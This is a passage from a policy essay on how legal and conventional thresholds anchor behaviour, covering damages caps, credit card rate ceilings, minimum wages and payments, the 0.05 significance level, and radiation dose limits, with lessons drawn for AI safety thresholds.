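Each side's expectation of what a court would award explains this. Plaintiffs expected more than defendants even without a cap. Suppose a plaintiff expects $600,000, a defendant expects $400,000, and a trial would cost each of them $100,000. The plaintiff will accept $500,000 or more and the defendant will pay up to $500,000, so they can settle only at that figure. A cap of $250,000 brings both expectations down to about the same amount and makes agreement easy. But if a $1 million cap raises the plaintiff's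 expectation to $700,000 and the defendant's to only $420,000, the plaintiff will want at least $600,000, the defendant will pay at most $520,000, and they will go to court.

These figures are invented, but the pattern matches the experiment, in which the high cap raised plaintiffs' estimates more than defendants'. Pogarsky and Babcock call this "motivated anchoring", because people gave the number more weight when it suited them. If the cap had only conveyed information about likely awards, it should have moved both sides' estimates by a similar amount, since both read the same law. In AI policy, a company and its critics could also give an official threshold more weight when it suits them, and publishing it would then leave them further apart.

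### Credit cards at 18 percent

In the 1970s and 1980s, many American states capped the interest that banks could charge on credit cards. About 80 percent of card issuers faced a cap of 18 percent a year. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan examined a Federal Reserve survey of roughly 200 banks from 1975 to 1982 in *Who Bears the Welfare Costs of Monopoly?* (2024). In 54 percent of the bank reports, both the highest and the lowest rate on new cards were exactly 18 percent.

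Borrowing was expensive for banks around 1980, so some surely charged the maximum because the ceiling was binding, meaning that they wanted to charge more and the law stopped them. Knittel and Stango (2001), in *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion* (final version 2003), examined whether this was true of all of them. Well over half of the issuers in their data charged the maximum. Using a statistical model that allowed for binding ceilings, they still found that a significant share of issuers matched a ceiling that was not binding.

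A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan report that, in Knittel and Stango's data, the gap between credit card rates and banks' cost of funds was wider in states with fairly low interest ceilings than in states with none. A ceiling that only held rates down would have narrowed the gap.

Knittel and Stango interpret this as tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Every bank gains if they all charge a high rate, but it would be illegal for them to discuss which rate to charge, so the published ceiling could serve as their focal point. In 1987 a Michigan consumer group complained that the state's ten largest issuers all charged 18 percent, although smaller banks had told the group they made a profit at 15 percent or less. On a balance of $1,000, the difference between 18 and 15 percent would have cost a borrower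 $30 a year.

Several of Knittel and Stango's findings suggest that bank managers were not simply anchored on 18 percent. An anchored manager would have no reason to care how many competitors the bank had, but issuers were more likely to collude at the ceiling where a few banks dominated the market, which makes coordination easier. They were less likely to do so where the ceiling was higher. New firms entered more often where the model indicated collusion, presumably because profits were good there, and less often where it indicated that the ceiling was binding. Collusion at the ceiling became less common as entry surged nationwide during the 1980s.

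Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan compare credit cards with other consumer loans, which were subject to the same ceilings. Rates on those loans followed the banks' costs closely, but card rates did not, even at banks whose lowest rate was below the cap and after a surprise interest rate cut of four percentage points in 1980. If a legal ceiling were enough to fix a price, it should have fixed the rates on both. Herkenhoff and Raveendranathan attribute the difference to weaker competition in credit cards, where banks needed a licence from a card network.

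There are two good reasons for caution. First, laboratory tests have failed to reproduce the effect. *Price ceilings as focal points?* (2009) reports an experiment in which participants set prices in an artificial market, and it rejects the idea that a ceiling helps sellers collude. Later experimenters designed a market to make collusion as easy as possible, but it was still no more common with a ceiling than without one. Participants dealt with each other briefly, whereas bankers faced the same competitors for years, but the failures leave the field evidence without laboratory support. Second, 18 percent may have been the customary rate before it was a legal limit. Bank of America's pilot card programme in 1958 charged 1.5 percent a month, or 18 percent a year, and some legislatures may have written the industry's own price into law. That would help explain why so many banks charged 18 percent,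 but not why their margins were wider in states with tight ceilings.

The tacit collusion account still fits the variation between markets best. It implies that a published limit is most likely to become the going rate when a few firms watch each other closely and all gain from doing the same thing. The leading AI developers are few and watch each other closely. It is less clear whether they all gain from stopping at the same level of safety work, since a company might prefer to advertise that it does more.

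### A minimum wage that outlasts its repeal

A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay they will accept. Economists often treat it as a fixed preference that depends on how much the worker values free time and what other jobs are available. On that view, a minimum wage limits what firms may offer without changing what workers will accept, so abolishing it should return the market to where it started.

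In *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages*, Falk, Fehr and Zehnder (2006) introduced a minimum wage in a laboratory labour market, with participants acting as firms and workers, and later removed it. Reservation wages, the lowest wages workers would accept, rose when the minimum was introduced and stayed higher after it was removed, so firms had to pay more than before it existed. Removing the minimum therefore changed employment much less than introducing it had.

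Anchoring could account for part of this, since workers had seen a number and their demands moved towards it. The paper prefers an explanation based on fairness, in which the minimum changed workers' idea of a decent offer, so a wage that had once seemed acceptable now seemed insulting. It suggests that this could explain why employers in real labour markets seldom use their right to pay certain workers less than the minimum, and why they often raise wages by more than the law requires when the minimum goes up. These larger raises count against pure anchoring, because an anchored worker would move towards the minimum and stop short of it, whereas a worker who regards it as the least that anyone should get may hold out for more.

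To separate the two explanations, experimenters could show another group the same figure as a random number with no legal force. If reservation wages rose as much as under a real minimum, fairness would not be needed to explain the rise. In a later experiment that offers a partial clue, researchers divided the market into two sectors and applied the minimum to only one. Skilled workers' demands rose after the minimum came in, but they found no evidence of an effect in the uncovered sector. Workers there may have decided that a rule for other people had no bearing on what they themselves deserved. *Great expectations*, a study of a minimum wage reform, points out that evidence from real labour markets is scarce because researchers rarely know the lowest wage that a job seeker would take.

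Governments revise and sometimes repeal AI thresholds, so it matters a great deal whether a threshold's influence outlasts the law. A number that changes only the legal consequences of an action should lose its influence when the law ends, but if it has changed what people regard as proper conduct, they may keep applying it for years, even if they know it no longer binds anyone.

### Minimum payments on credit cards

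A credit card statement lists the smallest payment that will avoid a penalty. Paying only that amount is expensive because interest builds up on the rest of the balance. Warwick Business School's *Is your credit card statement nudging you into more debt?* cites an official estimate that 1.6 million people in the United Kingdom were paying only the minimum.

Stewart (2009), in *The Cost of Anchoring on Credit-Card Minimum Repayments*, asked people how much they would pay toward an imaginary bill, which stated a minimum payment for some of them and not for others. Carleton University's *Credit card minimums* reports that the average repayment was £99, or 23 percent of the balance, with the minimum on the bill and £175, or 40 percent, without it. The minimum affected people who chose to pay part of the balance, according to the University of Warwick (2008), where Stewart worked. A regulator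 who introduced a minimum payment to protect borrowers from debt could therefore leave some of them owing more.

The bill in Stewart's experiment was imaginary, so participants' payments were not limited by what they could afford. Many real cardholders pay the minimum because they cannot afford more, and changing the statement will not help them. In *Minimum Payments and Debt Paydown in Consumer Credit Cards*, Keys and Wang (2019) found a way to distinguish these borrowers from anchored ones, using data covering a quarter of the American market. About 29 percent of accounts regularly paid the minimum or close to it. Keys and Wang looked at what borrowers did after card companies changed their formulas for setting the minimum.

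Suppose a borrower pays $50 a month when the minimum is $25, and the card company raises the minimum to $40. If $50 is all she can spare, she will keep paying $50, which still meets the requirement. If she has been choosing her payment by adding something to the minimum, she will now pay perhaps $65, which shows that she could have paid more before. ABC30's *Psychological phenomenon surrounding credit card bills*, a news story that quotes Keys, reports that between 9 and 20 percent of people base their payments on the minimum even if they can pay more.

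This is better evidence than responses to a hypothetical bill, because the borrowers were spending their own money. It does not prove that the cause is anchoring in the strict sense. Some borrowers may have taken the higher minimum as the bank's advice to repay faster. Others may follow a deliberate rule, such as paying double the minimum, so that they do not have to think about it each month. In either case the minimum affects what they consider an adequate payment, and a badly chosen minimum will mislead them.

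### Showing a second number

If a low minimum leads cardholders to pay less, regulators might add a higher figure to raise payments. The United States tried this with the CARD Act of 2009, which requires statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in 36 months and the interest it would save. For a debt of $3,000 at 18 percent, that payment is about $108, while the minimum would be $75 under a common formula of one percent of the balance plus the month's interest.

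The second number had very little effect. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues studied more than 160 million accounts in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2013) and found that the disclosure raised the share of borrowers paying the 36-month amount by about half a percentage point. Keys and Wang likewise found that fewer than 1 percent of accounts adopted the 36-month payment. Some borrowers could not afford the higher payment, and many probably never read that part of the statement. The minimum was also still displayed prominently, and it was still the only figure with a penalty for paying less. If the new figure did attract attention, it could also do harm, since a borrower who had planned to pay $300 might decide that $108 was plenty.

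Removing the first number seems to work better, at least when the choices are hypothetical. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates lenders, ran a hypothetical payment experiment with card users and matched their answers to their actual payments. When the researchers changed the payment screen to weaken the anchor, people stopped choosing the minimum and their average payment rose. More of them chose to pay in full, possibly because the total balance, which was already on the bill, had become their target.

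Guttman-Kenney (2021), one of the researchers on that project, lists a follow-up that examined real debts, *The Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers to Pay Down Credit Card Debt*. In this field trial, a lender hid the option of automatically paying only the minimum. Far fewer customers signed up for automatic minimum payments, but their debts hardly changed, partly because some chose a fixed amount only slightly higher and others did not set up automatic payments at all. Researchers who measured only the customers' choices on the screen would have judged the change a success. An AI regulator that published a recommended level of testing beside the legal minimum could make the same mistake if it counted how many companies endorsed the recommendation instead of measuring how much testing they did.

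### Which way a limit pulls

Whether a number is a floor or a ceiling may have little effect on how it anchors people. Robbennolt's review describes an experiment by Hinsz and Indahl in which mock jurors moved towards a figure whether it appeared as a limit or as a recommendation. The amount people would have chosen without the number matters more. The card minimum lowers payments because many borrowers would have paid far more, and the laboratory minimum wage raised demands because workers would have settled for less. Similarly, a high damages cap raises awards because jurors would otherwise have awarded less.

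Every limit can therefore affect people it was not aimed at. A floor forces up those below it and may draw down those well above it. A ceiling does the reverse. Suppose a law required at least 100 hours of outside testing before the release of a powerful AI model. A developer that had planned 20 hours would have to do five times as much, while one that had planned 500 might begin to regard 300 as generous. Total testing would rise if most developers had been careless, but if most had already been careful, it could fall without anyone breaking the law.

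Compute thresholds are harder to classify. A developer may legally train a model above 10^25 FLOP, but one that wants to avoid the extra duties will treat that figure as a ceiling. The damages experiments are not good evidence that smaller developers will train models closer to the threshold. Mock jurors can add $10 million to an award without paying anything themselves, whereas a developer that trains models with 10^23 FLOP would have to pay for a hundred times as much computing to reach 10^25. If the threshold influences such a developer, it is more likely to affect its opinions, such as how large a model it thinks needs outside testing, than the models it trains.

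Keys and Wang's method could help detect such a pull. If the European Union raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, a developer whose largest model had used 10^24 would be exempt from that rule before and after. If it then cut back its safety testing, the cost of compliance could not explain the cut. Researchers would still have to rule out other causes, such as a shortage of money or reassuring new evidence about models of that size, and they would need to have recorded how much testing the developer did before the threshold moved.

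## The 0.05 significance level in science

For most of a century, researchers in many fields have compared a quantity called the p-value with a threshold of 0.05, and results below that threshold help them win funding and get published, according to Scientific American's *The Significant Problem of P Values*. No law sets how strong a scientist's evidence must be before she announces a finding.

### What a p-value is

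A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times to see whether it is biased, and gets 15 heads. A fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 4.1 percent of the time, so the p-value is 0.041. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, as it is here. With one fewer head, the p-value would have been 0.115, and they would have called the result non-significant.

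The p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair. Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch (2004), in *The Null Ritual*, illustrate the difference with an HIV test that wrongly gives a positive result to one uninfected person in 10,000. If one person in 10,000 is infected, testing 10,000 people will produce about one correct positive and one false one. A positive result has a p-value of 0.0001 if we assume the person is uninfected, but the chance that the person is uninfected is about half.

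Many people who use p-values misunderstand them. Gigerenzer and colleagues report a survey at six German universities in which psychologists judged six statements, all false, about a result with a p-value of 0.01. All 44 students accepted at least one statement, as did 90 percent of the 39 professors and lecturers who did not teach statistics and 80 percent of the 30 statistics teachers. One in ten of the statistics teachers believed that the result absolutely proved the researcher's hypothesis.

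### Where the number came from

The British statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 0.05 level while working at an agricultural research station. When results follow a bell curve, one in 20 falls more than 1.96 standard deviations from the average. In *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, Fisher (1925) noted that this was nearly 2 and wrote that "it is convenient to take this point as a limit". The limit was also close to a test some of his readers would have known. They measured deviations in "probable errors", each about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and Fisher pointed out that three of these roughly equal two standard deviations.

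Fisher had other levels to choose from. The economist Francis Edgeworth had proposed a level of 0.005 in 1885, according to the blog post *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XXI*. In *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926), Fisher told readers who found one in 20 too lenient that they could use one in 50 or one in 100. He added that a fact was established only when a properly designed experiment rarely failed to reach the chosen level, so one significant result was a reason to run more experiments. Three years later he called the 5 percent level "arbitrary, but convenient", as quoted in *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023).

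In 1935 Fisher wrote that experimenters usually took 5 percent as their standard and were prepared to ignore results that fell short of it. But by 1956 he had rejected any fixed level, writing that "no scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" that applies from year to year and in all circumstances. He now wanted researchers to publish the exact p-value and let their colleagues judge it.

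In psychology, by contrast, Gigerenzer and colleagues describe how Arthur Melton, the editor of a leading journal, made significance testing a condition of publication in 1962 and took small p-values as the sign of a good experiment. In 1974 the American Psychological Association told authors in its publication manual not to infer trends from results that narrowly missed the usual levels. It compared a results section to a tax return, in which authors should take what was coming to them and no more. The association dropped this passage in 1983. Some psychologists disliked the pressure so much that they founded their own journals.

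If scientists had followed 0.05 because they trusted Fisher's judgement, its influence should have weakened when he changed his mind in 1956. Instead, enforcement grew stricter. This is imperfect evidence about their motives, because most psychology textbooks presented a single method without naming Fisher or his rivals, and few students can have known about his change of mind. By then, editors had also made 0.05 a cutoff for publication, so a researcher with a p-value of 0.06 risked rejection whatever she thought of Fisher.

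### Too many results just past the line

A notch at 0.05 should make p-values bunch just below it, and economists have found this bunching in their own journals. In *Star Wars* (2016), Brodeur, Lé and colleagues collected 50,000 tests that three leading journals published between 2005 and 2011. They found fewer p-values than expected between 0.10 and 0.25 and more than expected just below 0.05. They estimated that 10 to 20 percent of the results that only just reached significance should have been in the 0.10 to 0.25 range.

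A researcher can bring a p-value below 0.05 without inventing data, by trying different control variables, leaving out some of the sample, or continuing to collect data until the result is significant. Critics call this p-hacking, though the researcher may not realise she is doing it. If there is no real effect and she runs five independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 percent.

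Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2020), in *Methods Matter*, then examined 21,740 tests from 684 articles published in 25 economics journals in 2015 and 2018. They compared four ways of measuring cause and effect. In a randomised trial, the researcher assigns the treatment at random. The other three methods use events that the researcher did not control. Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change over time when only one of them is affected. Regression discontinuity compares cases on either side of a cutoff. The instrumental variables method uses an outside factor that affects who gets the treatment but does not influence the outcome in any other way.

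| Method | Results just past the 0.05 line, compared with results just short of it | Results with p-values from 0.01 to 0.05, compared with the expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | 18% more | 30% more |
| Difference-in-differences | 25% more | 6% more |
| Regression discontinuity | 3% more | Fewer |
| Randomised trials | Fewer | 6.5% more |

The middle column covers p-values from about 0.03 to 0.08. For the last column, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes estimated the expected number by fitting a curve to results so strong that nobody would have needed to improve them.

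Results from instrumental variables studies bunch the most, probably because these studies involve many choices that a researcher can adjust. At the stricter 0.01 level, where researchers have less to gain from crossing, the same tests showed no meaningful bunching for any method. A notch would produce both patterns. Economics seems to be a mild case, with 1.1 results just past the 0.05 line for every result just short of it. Earlier studies of political science and sociology had found more than two.

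Some of the apparent bunching comes from rounding. A paper might report an effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, which gives a ratio of exactly 2 and makes the result just significant at the 0.05 level. Before rounding, the ratio could have been anything from 1 to 5. When Kranz and Pütz corrected for rounding, the bunching at 0.05 in difference-in-differences studies shrank, though Brodeur, Cook and Heyes's other results held up. In a reply, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes acknowledged that the difference-in-differences result had been their "shakiest finding".

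It is harder to tell whether researchers improved their results or journals preferred significant ones. The 2016 article argued that selection by journals could not produce the observed pattern on its own, but Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) withdrew that argument in *Corrigendum to “Star Wars**”*. They showed that if journals published every significant result and one in ten of the others, a second peak would appear at the significance threshold even if no researcher had done anything wrong. They still think selection is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias*, by Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, supports them, because it found significant bunching in initial submissions and little change during review. But researchers who expect a rejection may never submit their non-significant results, so this evidence doesn't rule out selection before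 submission.

Another innocent explanation is that careful researchers plan studies just large enough to reach significance. If so, results from randomised trials should bunch the most, because their designers have the most control over sample size, but they bunch far less than those from instrumental variables studies. The blog post *Which economic methods are in practice statistically more honest than others?* (2020) quotes a critic who thinks the expected distribution rests on incorrect assumptions and bunching doesn't make a body of research less trustworthy. In *Comment on "Star Wars**"*, Gorajek and Malin (2021) collected data to check the method's more questionable assumptions, and their findings supported the original conclusions.

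### Reading a result as pass or fail

Bunching shows that researchers want to cross the 0.05 threshold, but they may do so purely to get published. In *Blinding Us to the Obvious?*, McShane and Gal (2016) tested whether the threshold also affects how researchers read evidence. They surveyed editorial board members of *Psychological Science* and authors from other top journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Respondents read about a study in which patients lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis in Group A and 7.5 months in Group B, and were asked which group had lived longer on average. The possible answers referred only to the patients in the study, so the p-value was irrelevant and the correct answer was always Group A. Respondents nevertheless tended to answer incorrectly when the p-value was 0.27.

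A critic could call this a trick question, since it is so easy that respondents may have assumed it was really about statistical significance. McShane and Gal reply that this is their point, because the mere presence of a p-value led trained researchers to answer a question nobody had asked. The criticism applies less to their other questions, which asked what would probably happen to future patients and what respondents would choose based on the data. A p-value is relevant to both, but the strength of evidence changes gradually, with no jump at 0.05. Respondents still attended mainly to which side of 0.05 the p-value fell on, and they ignored the size of the effect.

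Nobody's publication depended on these answers, so a notch can't directly explain them. Pure anchoring doesn't fit well either, since respondents sorted results into two groups rather than estimating a quantity that could drift towards 0.05. The closest explanation is that they treated compliance with the threshold as sufficient. That habit may still have begun with the notch, because these researchers had trained and worked in fields where editors treated 0.05 as decisive.

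### Move the line, justify it or drop it

Benjamin and dozens of co-authors proposed in *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018) that the significance level for new discoveries be lowered from 0.05 to 0.005. Their case depends on what share of tested hypotheses are true. Suppose researchers test 1,100 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies detect every true one. At the 0.05 level, 50 of the 1,000 false hypotheses will also pass, so about 33 percent of the 150 significant results will be wrong. At 0.005, only five false hypotheses will pass, or about 5 percent of the 105 significant results. *“A megateam of reproducibility-minded scientists” look to lowering the p-value* (2017), a blog post on the proposal, gives the same two percentages.

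The post also objects that p-values exaggerate the evidence only by a Bayesian standard, which requires an assumption about how likely each hypothesis was before the study. That assumption matters a great deal because, if half of the hypotheses were true, only about 5 percent of significant results would be wrong at the existing 0.05 level. With a stricter level, a study would also typically need about 70 percent more participants to keep an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

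Lakens and many co-authors replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that researchers should choose a level for each study and explain their choice before they collect data. Fisher's rivals Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had made a similar recommendation decades earlier, asking researchers to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of missing a real effect. A laboratory screening thousands of chemicals for a cheap second test might accept 0.10, while doctors deciding whether to adopt a dangerous operation might insist on 0.001. The proposal's weakness is that researchers can usually find a respectable reason for the level that suits them.

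McShane, Gal and colleagues argue in *Abandon Statistical Significance* (2017) for dropping the cutoff altogether. They would still let researchers report p-values, but as continuous quantities with no priority over other considerations, such as earlier evidence, data quality and whether there is a plausible mechanism. They think a stricter threshold would leave the basic problem in place. With a cutoff of 0.005, a p-value of 0.004 would pass and one of 0.006 would fail, though the two represent almost the same evidence.

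The best argument for a fixed threshold is that it limits how researchers can interpret a result after seeing it. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an imaginary researcher who waits to see his p-value and then claims whichever conventional significance level it meets. He has tested a claim only if some result would make him give it up, and without a threshold he could call 0.08 promising when he liked the hypothesis and weak when he did not.

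This argument supports choosing a line in advance, but not 0.05 in particular. It also requires researchers to commit to a method of analysis, because the economists whose results bunched at 0.05 knew where the line was and still had plenty of discretion over how to reach it. A fixed line is easiest to defend for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a drug, and is less necessary for a journal reporting what a study found.

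Practice has changed slowly. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes saw no discernible improvement in three top economics journals between 2005–2011 and 2018, and p-hacking in instrumental variables studies appeared to have grown worse. Eva Vivalt, who studied only development programmes, however, found less p-hacking in randomised trials after 2010. We can learn little from either result about the proposals of 2018, which came too late to affect those articles. An older reform is a discouraging precedent. In 1962 Jacob Cohen showed that experiments in a major psychology journal had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Gigerenzer and colleagues checked some 220 of the journal's articles from 2000 to 2002 and found a calculation of that chance in only nine.

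Nobody seems to have shown that one in 20 was the right standard for psychology or economics. Fisher chose it because it was convenient, textbook authors repeated it, and editors who needed a rule enforced the one their contributors already knew. The editors decided to have a pass mark, but they inherited the number, and none of them had worked out how much evidence should be enough. By the time Fisher rejected a fixed level, 31 years after his first book, the convention no longer depended on him. A developer that publishes a provisional pass mark for an AI safety evaluation, expecting to be able to withdraw it later, could likewise find that others keep using it.

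## Radiation dose limits and nuclear safety goals

Radiation protection has long had a safeguard against treating compliance with a limit as sufficient. A nuclear plant or hospital must keep people's doses below a legal limit and then reduce them further as far as it reasonably can. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose advice shapes radiation law worldwide, called for doses "as low as practicable" in 1959. In 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to keep its limits but drop the duty to reduce doses below them.

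### Why a dose limit is not a safe dose

The millisievert (mSv) measures radiation dose, adjusted for how much harm each type of radiation does. American rules use the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

Some injuries, such as skin burns, happen only above a certain dose, so a limit set below that dose really does mark a safe level. Cancer is different. A higher dose makes it more likely but no more severe, and nobody has established a dose below which the extra risk is zero. Regulators therefore use the linear no-threshold model, in which risk rises in proportion to dose from zero upwards. With the risk figure that the NRC uses in its 2026 proposal, the model is:

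extra lifetime risk of fatal cancer ≈ 0.00005 × total dose in mSv

Someone who received 1 mSv a year for 70 years would have an extra risk of 0.35 percent, on top of an ordinary risk of about 20 percent. A worker who received 50 mSv a year for 40 years, which American law allows, would have an extra risk of about 10 percent.

The main evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Their cancer risk rose in proportion to dose above about 100 mSv, but below that the effect is too small to detect. Of 100,000 people, about 20,000 would die of cancer anyway. If each received 10 mSv, the model predicts 50 more deaths, but chance alone can easily shift the total by 100.

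The model is therefore an assumption at low doses, and some scientists think that cells repair the damage from such doses. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reports that presenters at an NRC meeting in July 2025 disagreed about whether the model suits low doses. Even if there is a dose below which radiation does no harm, the limit for workers might be above it. The NRC's proposal cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of what an American worker may receive in a year.

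A dose limit marks the level above which regulators consider the risk unacceptable. They tolerate the risk below it, but it is still worth reducing. When the NRC last overhauled its rules, in 1991, it chose the worker limit by comparing the risk of fatal cancer with the risk of dying in other industries.

### The limits and the duty below them

| | ICRP recommendation | United States limit |
|---|---|---|
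| Workers | 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, and never more than 50 mSv in one year | 50 mSv a year |
| Public | 1 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year |

An American worker may receive up to 250 mSv over five years, while the ICRP recommends no more than 100 mSv. The NRC took its worker limit from the ICRP's 1977 advice and kept it in 1991, although the ICRP was then lowering its own. In 2012 the commissioners rejected a staff proposal to work towards a lower limit. The NRC did, however, adopt the ICRP's newer advice on the limit for the public. Regulators evidently do not always adopt an expert body's new number, even when they still use its earlier one.

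Operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which means they must keep trying to reduce doses that are already below the limits (Pappas, 2026, *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*). They don't have to reach the lowest dose physically possible. The NRC said in 2021 that compliance depended on whether an operator had taken reasonable measures to track exposures and, if necessary, reduce them.

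One way to decide what is reasonable is to put a price on dose. The NRC values each person-rem avoided (one rem to one person, or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people) at $5,200 in 2014 dollars. New shielding that spared 20 workers 1 mSv each would avoid two person-rem, so it would be worth up to $10,400. A $50,000 robot with the same benefit would not be worth buying on this test.

This calculation includes only the total dose, so the plan that scores best could give most of it to one worker. The ICRP introduced dose constraints partly to prevent that. A constraint is a planning value, set below the limit, for the dose that any one person may receive from a particular source. Planners reject options that would exceed it and look for the best of the rest. The constraint leaves room for error, much as the safety margins in some AI companies' policies are meant to. The ICRP (2007) kept its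 dose limits and strengthened the system of constraints, which regulators had been slow to use, partly because the ICRP had not explained them clearly.

### Why doses are often far below the limit

American figures for releases into the air do not show doses rising towards the limit, as they should if operators treated it as sufficient. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined 412 nuclear and other licensed facilities and found that most gave the public no more than 0.01 mSv a year, a hundredth of the public limit. A few came close to 0.1 mSv, the constraint that the NRC later applied to such releases, and none exceeded it. But the EPA used these studies to judge whether the constraint was strict enough, so the constraint may have followed existing practice.

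The NRC credits ALARA with keeping doses low in general. Better shielding and remote-controlled tools would also have lowered doses, and plants have their own reasons to use them, since workers who stay well under the limit remain available for other jobs.

Operators' spending is better evidence that the duty matters. An operator that cared only about the limit would pay nothing to reduce doses below it, and one that followed the NRC's price would pay no more than $5,200 per person-rem avoided. The NRC says companies' own benchmarks are generally much higher. Fear of inspectors probably explains some of this, but the benchmarks also vary widely between companies under the same duty, so company policy must matter too.

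In January 2026 the Energy Department removed ALARA, the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, from its radiation rules without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC's licensees remained under the duty, which allows a cleaner comparison than was possible before. If worker doses rose at the department's sites but not elsewhere, the removal would be the most likely explanation. If doses stayed the same for the first few years, that would prove little, because the shielding and work routines at those sites date from when the duty applied.

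### How safe is safe enough?

A dose limit works for routine exposure, which people can measure. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that regulators have to estimate their probability instead. American law requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it, and for decades regulators approved reactors without saying how much risk remained.

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes how that changed. A 1975 government study provided a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, multiply the probabilities along each chain and add up the results. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency pump fails one time in 100, and its backup then fails one time in ten, that chain would cause an accident once in a million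 years. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, two inquiries urged the NRC to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be.

The NRC's advisory committee responded in 1980 with two numbers for each risk, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal. It also wanted plants that met these rules to make further improvements if the cost was low enough for the number of lives they would save. The NRC's 1982 draft kept a similar duty, but the version it adopted in 1983 for a two-year trial did not. Under that version, no further cost-benefit analysis should take place once a plant met all the numerical objectives, so the NRC had deliberately made compliance sufficient for accident risks.

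The final policy, issued in 1986, says that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden death that an average person nearby already faces from other accidents. If one person in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the reactor may add a yearly risk of one in two million. It should also add no more than 0.1 percent to the cancer risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had wanted 1 percent.

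The cancer goal is much stricter than the dose limit. If the ordinary lifetime cancer risk is 20 percent, the goal allows an extra 0.02 percentage points, while a lifetime at the public dose limit adds 0.35 points, about 17 times as much. The goal applies to the average risk across the local population, whereas the limit protects the most exposed person. Even with that difference, reading the dose limit as the NRC's view of an acceptable cancer risk would be a serious mistake.

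To check a plant against the 0.1 percent rule, analysts must estimate the chance that the reactor core is damaged, how much radioactive material would then escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would die. Each step adds uncertainty, so engineers often stop at the first and use core-damage frequency as a substitute, usually with a goal of less than one event per 10,000 years of reactor operation. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that means less than one event per century on average. Many countries now use core-damage frequency in their safety goals.

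The figure of one in 10,000 was older than the 0.1 percent rule, and its supporters chose it for different reasons. The advisory committee thought it would be hard to demonstrate a much lower frequency with confidence. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen only once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. The reactor company General Atomic used the same frequency to decide which accidents a design must handle without injuring the public, and linked it to the total lifetime of the American nuclear programme. The two industry proposals went to the same subcommittee of the advisory committee in July 1980, so the groups may have influenced one another. They may also have reached the same figure partly because rounding to powers of ten leaves few numbers to choose from.

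### When an estimate counts as proof

Critics object that regulators treat these estimates as proof that a plant is safe enough. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaign group, compared estimates for similar plants. Watts Bar and Sequoyah in Tennessee have the same reactor design and owner, yet an accident was first estimated to be about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After recalculation, it was twice as likely. The group also found that a backup shutdown system in General Electric reactors had been much less reliable in use than calculated. If recalculation can change a comparison more than sixfold, an estimate slightly under one in 10,000 is weak evidence that a plant meets the goal.

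The NRC has conceded much of this, describing such methods in one statement as not yet precise enough to do more than supplement its other ways of judging safety. It relies on defence in depth, a series of physical barriers around the fuel, so that safety does not depend on one calculation. In its 1982 draft, the NRC also said the numbers should aid professional judgement, not replace it.

This reply holds as long as the numbers remain only an aid. NRC staff wrote in 2000 that the 1986 policy "was not a regulation" but influenced various regulatory decisions, mainly through the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants need safety upgrades. In those decisions, a favourable risk estimate can weaken the case for an upgrade even though the goal has no legal force of its own. Such estimates may soon matter more, because a licensing rule the NRC completed in March 2026 lets designers use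 risk analyses to determine safety requirements (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026).

The 1983 version of the goals also excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk. The NRC said it would keep that risk very low by other means, but a plant could meet every numerical goal and still be easy to attack.

### The proposal to drop the duty

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the no-threshold model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the proposal would be the most significant revision of the radiation standards since 1991. A timeline by the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists the final rule for 17 February 2027.

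The NRC kept the no-threshold model because it found no suitable alternative. It also concluded that the science did not support a purely "go/no-go" system, in which operators would only have to show they were under a limit. It would nevertheless replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which specified doses trigger specified precautions. For example, workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year would need training, and those expected to receive more than 5 mSv would need individual monitoring. The NRC would also raise the constraint on releases into the air from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year.

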